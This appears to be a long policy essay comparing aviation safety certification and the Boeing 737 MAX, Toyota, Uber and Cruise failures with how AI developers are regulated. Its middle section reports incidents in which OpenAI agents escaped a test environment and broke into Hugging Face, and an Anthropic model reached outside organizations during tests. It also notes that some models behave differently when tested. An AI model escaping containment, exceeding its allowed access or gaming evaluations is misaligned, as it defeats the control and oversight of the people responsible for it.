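Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. A system that relies on this one sensor will go wrong just as often, which is acceptable for a major failure but 10,000 times too often for a catastrophic one. If the system acts only when two independent sensors agree, it goes wrong only if both give false readings in the same hour. The chance of that is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion.

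Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would respond within a few seconds, so its analysis did not require a second sensor. If Boeing had assumed the ten seconds its test pilot took to respond, the failure would have counted as catastrophic, and relying on a single sensor would have broken the rules.

Certification continues after an aircraft enters service. Manufacturers must report certain defects to the FAA within 24 hours of identifying them, and airlines file their own reports. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, which everyone who operates the aircraft must follow.

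Finally, the FAA can ground a fleet or limit production. It was slow to use this power on the MAX. In December 2018, after the first crash, its analysts estimated that the aircraft could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the fault wasn't fixed. The FAA had already ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond to the fault. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed in March 2019.

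### Checks by the manufacturer's own employees

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a large aircraft. Congress therefore lets it authorize a manufacturer's employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. At the time of the MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people supervised them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the program's 91 certification plans.

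Delegation can be sensibly defended: Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone in government, and flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on people like them. But Boeing paid them and decided their promotions, and the managers who handled their questions, such as the one about the single sensor, were also responsible for the schedule.

Delegation explains only part of the failure, since the FAA's own staff agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had redesigned the system. Even an agency that does all its own checking depends on the manufacturer to tell it what has changed.

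### What the FAA did after the crashes and the door-plug blowout

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. It also stopped letting Boeing certify finished MAX aircraft and inspected each one itself before delivery. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates approval of critical design features. The law also allows fines for managers who interfere with employees working on the FAA's behalf.

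On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and had not put four bolts back.

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. Later that month it limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month until it was satisfied with the quality of the work. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

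A production limit directly reduces schedule pressure. A factory manager gains nothing by hurrying if the company isn't allowed to deliver the extra aircraft, and the quickest way to get the limit raised is to do better work. The effect was weaker in practice because for more than a year Boeing could not build even the 38 aircraft a month that the limit allowed.

Fines put much less pressure on Boeing. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines totaling $3.1 million for violations around the time of the blowout, about a twentieth of what an airline pays for one MAX. In one case, according to the agency, a Boeing employee pressed a colleague who was checking aircraft on the FAA's behalf to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The 2020 law had already made such interference punishable.

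### What AI developers face for each function

| Function | Aircraft makers | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Type certificate | None required; a voluntary US review of up to 30 days |
| Evidence against standards | Published limits on failures | EU duty to evaluate models and reduce risks; California duty to publish a safety framework |
| Reporting of faults | 24 hours for certain defects | EU "without undue delay"; California 15 days; New York 72 hours from January 2027 |
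| Grounding and production limits | FAA can order both | EU can request a withdrawal and fine a refusal; the US has used export controls once |

Neither the EU nor the United States requires an AI developer to obtain a certificate before it releases a model. In that narrow sense, the common claim that AI developers have no certifying regulator is correct. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate models before release. But under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text of that power, its AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate a serious risk, and the developer doesn't have to wait for the result before releasing the model.

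President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asks developers to give the US government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The review is voluntary, and the government gained no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell what standard a model must meet, because officials completed the testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

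On the most pessimistic assumptions in the earlier example, a 30-day delay would cost Anthropic's shareholders about 3 percent of the company's value, or $57 billion. If every developer waited 30 days, none would fall behind the others, and most of that loss would disappear. If the review is voluntary, a rival may skip it and get ahead.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the FAA's demand for proof. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce risks to the public. Developers must also protect the models from theft. Until a European standard is available, they can show compliance by following a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

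The Commission began enforcing these duties on schedule on 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed other parts of the law. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk uses of AI will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law lets the developer set its own level of safety, and lower it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, whereas Boeing could not relax the limit on catastrophic failures itself.

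New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have given the state legal grounds to stop a release, although developers would still have judged the risk themselves. The governor and legislators replaced that version with a law much closer to California's.

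In July 2026, before the Commission could enforce the EU's reporting rules, OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also told the AI Office. They conclude that developers had to report this incident but may not have to report future ones.

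California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The FAA, by contrast, expects companies to report defects before anyone is hurt.

**Grounding.** Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

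A fine tied to last year's sales is small for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so its largest possible fine in 2026 is about $138 million. It took in more than that every day in the third quarter. The maximum will exceed $1 billion in 2027, because Anthropic had already taken in $33 billion by September 2026. Losing the European market would cost far more than either fine, but the Commission has not yet asked any frontier developer to withdraw a model.

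The closest equivalent to grounding an aircraft so far came on 12 June 2026, when the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities.

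By 27 June the government was deciding which companies could use the models, and OpenAI had agreed to let it screen the users of a new model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). OpenAI agreed voluntarily, but the government had just shut down a competitor's best products. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

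The United States can therefore take a model off the market within hours, although nobody designed export controls for this purpose. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, describes the order as unprecedented. Export law restricts who may receive a technology and does not define how safe a model has to be. Boeing had a list of the changes required to return the MAX to service, but a developer trying to avoid an order like the one Anthropic received has no such list. It may therefore put more effort into its relations with officials than into testing.

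### Europe's first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the law. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An employee whose managers ignore a warning can now report it outside the company, as Boeing's delegated employees in principle could.

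Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Commission is investigating the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organizations during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

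The case may fail because the AI Act does not cover models that a developer uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, even mandatory approval at release would have come too late to prevent the attack, because the agents escaped during development. Aviation law, by contrast, requires permission for test flights as well.

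The AI Office also has few people. Its evaluation unit has 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), fewer than the FAA office that oversaw only Boeing and still failed to keep track of it.

### Checks that act after harm

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it can usually seek fines only after a company has broken an earlier order or a specific rule.

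California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general makes the growth-pressure argument in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state has not yet proved this, and blaming growth does not show that investors demanded the haste.

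The state says about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

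California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its commercial company. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, or about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue. Courts sometimes count each customer who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation, and a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The state has also asked the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices. Complying could slow the company down, and it can spare money more easily than time.

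The FTC and California rely partly on laws against misleading the public. These laws punish a company for breaking its safety promises, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. But the FAA's standards apply to Boeing whatever it has promised.

Victims can also sue for compensation. Boeing's 2021 criminal settlement included $500 million for the families of those killed, and many families brought their own lawsuits. People harmed by AI will often find it harder to prove who caused the harm. Even if they win, they can recover only as much as the company has.

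### Compulsory insurance

This last limit weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, but would go bankrupt after paying $300 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. On average, the risk causes $10 billion of damage a year, of which the developer would pay only $3 billion. If removing the risk costs $5 billion a year, the public would want the developer to do it, but its shareholders would save money if it didn't.

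If the law made the developer insure against the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year. An insurer that could confirm the developer had taken the precaution would charge almost nothing, so the developer would spend $5 billion on the precaution to save about $10 billion in premiums. The developer would also face the cost of the risk every year instead of only after a disaster, so shareholders would see a risk in the accounts that they otherwise could not price.

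Insurance can also make a company more careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. If the insurer in the example charged $10 billion whether or not the developer took the precaution, the developer would have no financial reason to take it. Boeing's directors had some of this protection when insurers paid their settlement with shareholders.

Trout examines when an insurer's inspections and discounts outweigh moral hazard. These measures can help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because companies face little market penalty for them and overconfident founders tend to underestimate them.

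Trout proposes a narrow insurance mandate that covers only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies tend to exclude. Ideally, the few leading developers would jointly own one specialized insurer that covers them all. He would not let a developer use a subsidiary as its only insurer, since it would then be insuring itself. He does not expect such an arrangement to appear unless governments require it.

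Joint ownership would change the race between developers by giving each a financial reason to worry about the most careless among them. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement, in which a serious accident at any reactor can leave the operators of all the others owing roughly $160 million per reactor. AI developers in such a pool could lose money if a rival cut its tests short and an accident followed, whereas today they mostly feel pressure to cut theirs too.

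Mandatory insurance for AI developers would be hard to price. Aviation insurers can study decades of crashes, but nobody knows whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Insurers also couldn't easily cover the full loss. In 2025 all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had less than $1 trillion of capital between them. Requiring less coverage would still help, but it would leave developers unable to pay the damages from the very largest disasters.

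### Two readings of Boeing

People who worry about AI often argue that investor pressure is more dangerous where no regulator can refuse approval. Boeing at least had to convince the FAA, and after the second crash the agency grounded the company's best-selling aircraft until it was fixed. The wider safety record supports this argument. US passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. Certification can't explain all of that record, since pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers also improved.

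Skeptics reply that Boeing's regulator had all the powers it needed, and 346 people still died. Certification may even have made things worse, because airlines and foreign regulators trusted the FAA's approval and looked less closely themselves. The rules on pilot training also gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS.

Regulators can fail, as skeptics say, but the way the FAA failed is not a reason to do without one. If its engineers had known about the redesign of MCAS, they could have demanded a second sensor, and Boeing would have had to comply whatever its investors thought. An AI agency would need its own technical staff and the right to inspect models during development, because a developer under pressure will be tempted to call a new model a minor update.

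The response to the crashes also suggests that having several regulators is better than having one. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. The EU could likewise act first on AI if the US government hesitated, though the export controls show that the US government may sometimes be the first to act.

### Why AI certification would be hard even with a willing agency

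An agency with enough staff and power would still have to decide what counts as safe. The FAA can ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours because engineers know how to estimate that rate. They measure how often each part fails and work out which combinations of failures would bring down the aircraft. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, so engineers can't estimate its risk this way.

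Testing the whole model is a poor substitute. If a model passes N independent tests without a dangerous error, its error rate is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence. A filter that blocked all 10,000 prompts in a test could still let through 3 in 10,000. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a dangerous error.

Even this calculation is valid only if the tests resemble real use. People who want to misuse a model will keep trying prompts until one works, whereas turbulence isn't aimed at a wing's weakest point. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. The FAA approves an aircraft for specified speeds, weights and altitudes, but customers use the same AI model to write poems and to run computer networks, often with tools that did not exist when the developer tested it.

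Time is the other obstacle. The MAX took five years to certify, while most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so even a one-year review would outlast the product. The American plan for a 30-day review fits the industry's pace better, but Apollo's inconclusive tests of Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that 30 days could be too short.

The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), wants the US government to insist on verifiable evidence instead of trusting the institutions involved. For now, evidence about a developer's procedures would be easier to verify than evidence that a model is safe. An inspector can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet, whether outside testers had the time they asked for, and whether the company released the version it tested. The FAA does something similar when it approves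 a factory's quality system. Such checks could not rule out a dangerous model, but they would make it harder to skip a test to save two weeks.

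## Growth pressure at Toyota, Uber and Cruise

When Boeing built the MAX, it was selling an old design in a market it shared with one rival. An AI developer is more like a company that is expanding fast or racing to open a new market. Three companies like this had well-documented safety failures: Toyota, which set out to take a much larger share of the world's car sales, and the self-driving units of Uber and General Motors (GM). If growth pressure is dangerous in itself, we should find that their managers gave up safety for speed or volume while the companies had plenty of money.

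### Toyota's drive for market share

In 2002 Toyota set a goal of selling 15 percent of the world's cars by early in the next decade. Its yearly sales rose from 6.1 million vehicles to 8.9 million in the five years to March 2008, and in 2008 it passed GM as the world's largest carmaker. Toyota earned a record profit of $17 billion in the last of those five years, and investors rewarded the expansion by valuing the company at more than GM and Ford combined.

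On 28 August 2009, four people died near San Diego when their Toyota-made Lexus, on loan from a dealer, crashed. The dealer had fitted a floor mat made for another model, and the mat trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled millions of cars because of floor mats and, in January 2010, millions because of pedals that could stick. *'I Am Deeply Sorry,' Toyota Chief Tells US Congress*, a Voice of America report from that February, puts the total at more than eight million vehicles worldwide and links defects to at least 39 deaths. By that summer, US regulators had confidently traced only one fatal crash to a defect, the one near San Diego.

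Akio Toyoda, a grandson of the founder, had become president two months before that crash. He told a House committee on 24 February 2010 that he feared "the pace at which we have grown may have been too quick" (Toyota, 2010). He said Toyota's traditional priorities of safety first, quality second and volume third had become confused. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota president apologizes at House hearing* also quotes him admitting that the company had grown faster than it could develop its people.

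This testimony is weaker evidence than it seems, though people who cite Toyota as a warning about growth rely heavily on it. Toyoda was apologizing for an expansion that earlier presidents had led. Some members of Congress also suspected a fault in the electronic throttle, and admitting one would have been far more expensive than admitting that the company had grown too fast.

Toyota denied that the electronics were at fault. Its company history, *Section 3. Recommitment to Quality*, recounts its explanation that the throttle had backup safeguards to limit or stop the engine if something went wrong. The US Transportation Department asked NASA engineers to check. In February 2011, after ten months, they reported finding no electronic fault that could cause dangerous high-speed acceleration. The known mechanical causes were floor mats and sticking pedals, and in many other cases drivers had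 apparently pressed the wrong pedal. NASA cautioned that failing to find an electronic fault did not prove that none existed. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after an expert testified that the throttle software was defective.

Fast growth doesn't easily explain a badly fitted floor mat, but there is better evidence about how Toyota handled complaints. In 2007, after reports of trapped pedals, it recalled 55,000 mats but did not modify the cars. An internal presentation from July 2009 listed the limited recall as a success that had saved more than $100 million. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge and admitted misleading customers about both the mats and the sticking pedals.

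Avoiding an expensive recall is ordinary cost-cutting, and Toyota had been running a program since 2000 to cut the cost of its main parts by 30 percent. The company was therefore under both growth and cost-cutting pressure, and it made the 2007 decision in a year of very high profits. US regulators had investigated unwanted acceleration several times since 2003 without forcing a large recall. Toyota stopped selling eight models in the United States only in January 2010, at the government's urging.

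### Uber's test cars in Arizona

Uber lost money on its ride-hailing service, partly because it had to pay drivers. Its co-founder, Travis Kalanick, called self-driving cars "existential" for the company (Axios, *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks*, 2019). Uber set up the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) to develop them. According to Carrier Management (2019), Uber spent $230 million in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018 on self-driving cars and smaller projects such as flying cars.

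Uber was behind its rivals despite the spending. In December 2016 it began testing in San Francisco without the permit California required. One car ran a red light, and regulators ended the tests within about a week. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which had no safety review for such tests. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that Uber planned to open a self-driving taxi service there by December 2018. Uber was also preparing for an IPO.

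At first, each Uber test car carried one person to watch the road, ready to take over, and another to record how the software behaved. In the autumn of 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person, despite some employees' safety concerns. Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to put more test cars on the road and that a new tablet had made the recording simpler.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software classified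 her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, preventing the crash would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software was designed to wait one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It then sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had ruled out braking hard just to reduce the force of a collision without preventing it. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

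Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Before testing resumed nine months later, Uber fixed the interference by changing its own radar's frequency.

The operator was supposed to make up for all of this, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It attributed her long distraction partly to Uber's inadequate safety culture. ATG had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no manager who worked only on safety. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Uber had also removed the second operator, who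 would have been the person most likely to notice that she was watching her phone.

*Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that a manager in Uber's self-driving unit wrote to executives about safety problems days before the crash.

Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees later that year. They said the project's leaders feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel it, and wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride. In November 2017 a member of the product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a planned demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard.

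Uber's engineers said they disabled the brakes because sudden maneuvers could endanger other drivers, and the NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a maneuver might be technically reasonable in an unfinished system. It is therefore not clear that Uber did this to please the boss. The evidence about incentives is firmer. Some staff received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, though Uber said these went to only a few people and had since ended. Uber also acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". One such measure was how far a car drove without human help, which could discourage an operator from taking over.

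Uber stopped its tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. The company returned to public roads in December 2018 with two operators per car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. Two years later it handed the unit over to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

ATG had plenty of money in 2018, but its leaders could not count on keeping it. An AI developer preparing for a funding round may be in the same position.

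### Cruise's race with Waymo

GM bought Cruise, a San Francisco company developing driverless taxis, in 2016. In October 2021, GM (2021) told investors that it was becoming a "growth company" that would double its revenue by 2030 and raise its profit margins. It said Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade, more than a third of GM's average revenue at the time. Cruise's own target for 2025 was $1 billion, so reaching $50 billion by 2030 would have meant more than doubling its revenue every year for five years. White and Tiwary reported for Reuters that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, later repeated the forecast and called Cruise a "giant growth opportunity".

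Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. Its main competitor there was Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. Its software had wrongly registered a collision from the side, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. It was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles of driving.

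The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what the company told officials after the crash, and Cruise (2024) released the firm's report in January. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees had learned that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Some of them briefed regulators that day. They played the full video, or tried to, and waited for questions instead of mentioning the dragging themselves. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Reporters saw only a video that ended before the Cruise car hit her.

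Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision, and one of them wrote that they were "under siege". Cruise omitted the dragging from the first two written reports it had to send to the federal road safety agency. Its leaders had made a paralegal mainly responsible for preparing the reports, and the legal department provided little oversight.

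The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. The firm worked for Cruise and GM, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. In a November 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the whole video immediately, but the DMV said it received the footage ten days later, and only after asking for it (Michigan Public, 2023). Cruise then took all of its nearly 1,000 cars off the road, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. California could act this quickly because Cruise needed a permit to operate, whereas no AI developer needs one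 to keep selling a model.

It is hard to establish how much of this was due to growth pressure. Off the Kuff's *Another look at Cruise*, a blog post, quotes a New York Times article in which company insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety. They said Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo the way Uber dominated its smaller rival, Lyft. But neither investigation Cruise commissioned tested this explanation. The law firm did not assess the safety of the cars, and the engineering firm Exponent, which analyzed the crash, did not review Cruise's safety culture. The law firm also noted that Cruise ran largely independently of GM, so a revenue target that Barra gave investors may have had little effect on Cruise's engineers.

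Growth pressure more plausibly explains why Cruise said so little about the dragging. The company wanted to expand in San Francisco and several other cities, and a video of its car dragging a woman could have turned regulators and the public against it. But the video could also have harmed a company with no plans to grow.

In November 2023, less than two months after the crash, GM announced a $10 billion share buyback and said it would cut Cruise's spending. In December 2024 it stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition (GM, 2024). Mathews (2024) puts GM's total spending on Cruise since 2016 at more than $10 billion. S&P Global reports that closing the business would cut the current spending of $2 billion a year by more than half.

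Once its growth looked doubtful, Cruise came under pressure to cut costs instead of pressure to grow. The same could happen at an AI developer after an accident or a few disappointing quarters, just when its safety staff had the most work to do.

### How little the missing precautions would have cost

None of the three companies skipped a precaution because it could not pay for it.

| Company | What it did without | Likely cost | Money available |
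|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | A wider recall over floor mats in 2007 | More than $100 million, by its own estimate | About $14 billion of profit in the year to March 2007 |
| Uber | A second operator in each Tempe test car | About $15 million a year, assuming $60,000 per operator | $384 million spent on self-driving and related projects in 2017 |
| Cruise | Telling every regulator about the dragging | Almost nothing | About $2 billion a year from GM and other investors |

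Toyota is the clearest case of a company cutting costs, and it saved less than 1 percent of a year's profit. The case shows that a profitable, growing company can still be careless for a small saving.

Uber could have paid for a second operator in each car with about 4 percent of its self-driving budget. But it employed 254 operators in Tempe, and to keep two in each car it would have had to hire about as many again and train them for at least three weeks, or run roughly half as many cars. Operators were scarce for Uber in the way that compute and testing time are scarce for AI developers. Uber itself told the NTSB that it reduced this safeguard in order to expand faster, which is the most direct evidence of that motive in any of the three cases.

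Cruise could have described the dragging to regulators in one sentence. A larger safety budget might have improved its software, but it would not have made executives more willing to report bad news.

### The problem of choosing companies that failed

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence that growth pressure causes accidents unless we know how common it was among companies that did not fail. Suppose 20 companies make dangerous products, 16 of them are under strong growth pressure, and three have serious accidents. Even if the pressure had no effect on safety, there would be a 49 percent chance that all three were under pressure. If only 10 of the 20 were under pressure, the chance would be about 11 percent. In the self-driving industry, nearly every company was under growth pressure.

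Each accident also had other causes. Toyota's dealer fitted the wrong mat, Uber's operator was watching television, and another driver hit the pedestrian before Cruise's car did. Growth pressure could still have contributed, since the companies were responsible for guarding against foreseeable mistakes by other people. But because of these other causes, we can't tell how many of the accidents would have happened at a company that was growing slowly.

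Waymo is the most useful comparison because it competed with Cruise in the same city, under the same regulators and at the same time. *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025) describes both companies' cars blocking emergency vehicles and stalling at intersections, and contrasts Waymo's caution with Cruise's rush to expand across the country. Waymo was expanding into more cities when GM gave up on robotaxis, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*.

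Waymo's safety record was much better than its rivals'. In a 2024 study, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million miles of driverless travel and found two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Waymo helped write the study, but insurance claims are harder to manipulate than a company's own count of near misses. However, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some had driven past stopped school buses.

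Waymo also faced pressure from investors. In 2018 analysts at Morgan Stanley estimated its value at $175 billion, but outside investors reportedly valued it at only about $30 billion when they first bought shares in 2020. In 2022 the hedge fund TCI, an Alphabet shareholder, publicly demanded that Waymo's losses fall dramatically. As far as anyone knows, Waymo's managers did not respond by removing safeguards in the way Uber did, so growth pressure evidently does not make a serious failure inevitable.

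One reason may be that Waymo was ahead. It grew out of a Google project that began in 2009, four years before Cruise's founding and six before Uber set up ATG. In the race model of AI development described earlier, the leading team can be more cautious the larger its lead, while teams that know they are behind cut safety to catch up. Uber and Cruise were both trying to catch up with Waymo. If the same pattern holds in AI, the developers most likely to rush are those that have promised investors they will lead but are still behind. But Waymo's greater experience may also have made its cars safer, whatever its managers' attitude to risk.

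The comparison also relies on uneven evidence. Uber's emails and Cruise's internal messages became public because of their accidents, and nobody has searched Waymo's files in the same way. Waymo's employees may also have complained about deadlines and regulators. A fairer test would choose companies by the financial pressure they were under, before anyone knew which would have accidents.

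## What studies have measured about financial pressure and safety

Economists have run fairer tests of how financial pressure affects safety in airlines, mines and thousands of ordinary workplaces, where accidents happen often enough to measure. The results depend heavily on the type of pressure. A shortage of money usually makes a company more dangerous, but a boom can too, because stopping work then loses more money.

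### Companies short of money

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident records of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their profitability the year before. Using the previous year's profit keeps the cost of an accident from distorting the comparison. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

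The link between profitability and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This makes it less likely that the link exists because good managers run airlines that are both profitable and safe.

The link came mostly from smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect on accidents among the six largest, which included American, Delta and United. She suggested that the FAA may have supervised the large airlines more closely, or that they could raise money more easily in bad years.

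*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used far more data, drawing on injury records from about 25,000 workplaces of 2,251 listed US companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ, injuries were 5.6 percent higher the following year.

Debt can be a symptom of other trouble, so Cohn and Wardlaw also examined three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008, and swings in the oil price, which affected how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses. Each time, injuries fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less. They estimated that raising cash flow by one standard deviation would cut injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent.

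Each event alone is weak evidence. The oil test relied on 150 workplaces at only 19 companies, and the companies hit hardest by the credit crisis already differed from the others before it began. But any rival explanation would have to account for all three events. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, though its sample was small and it counted violations rather than injuries.

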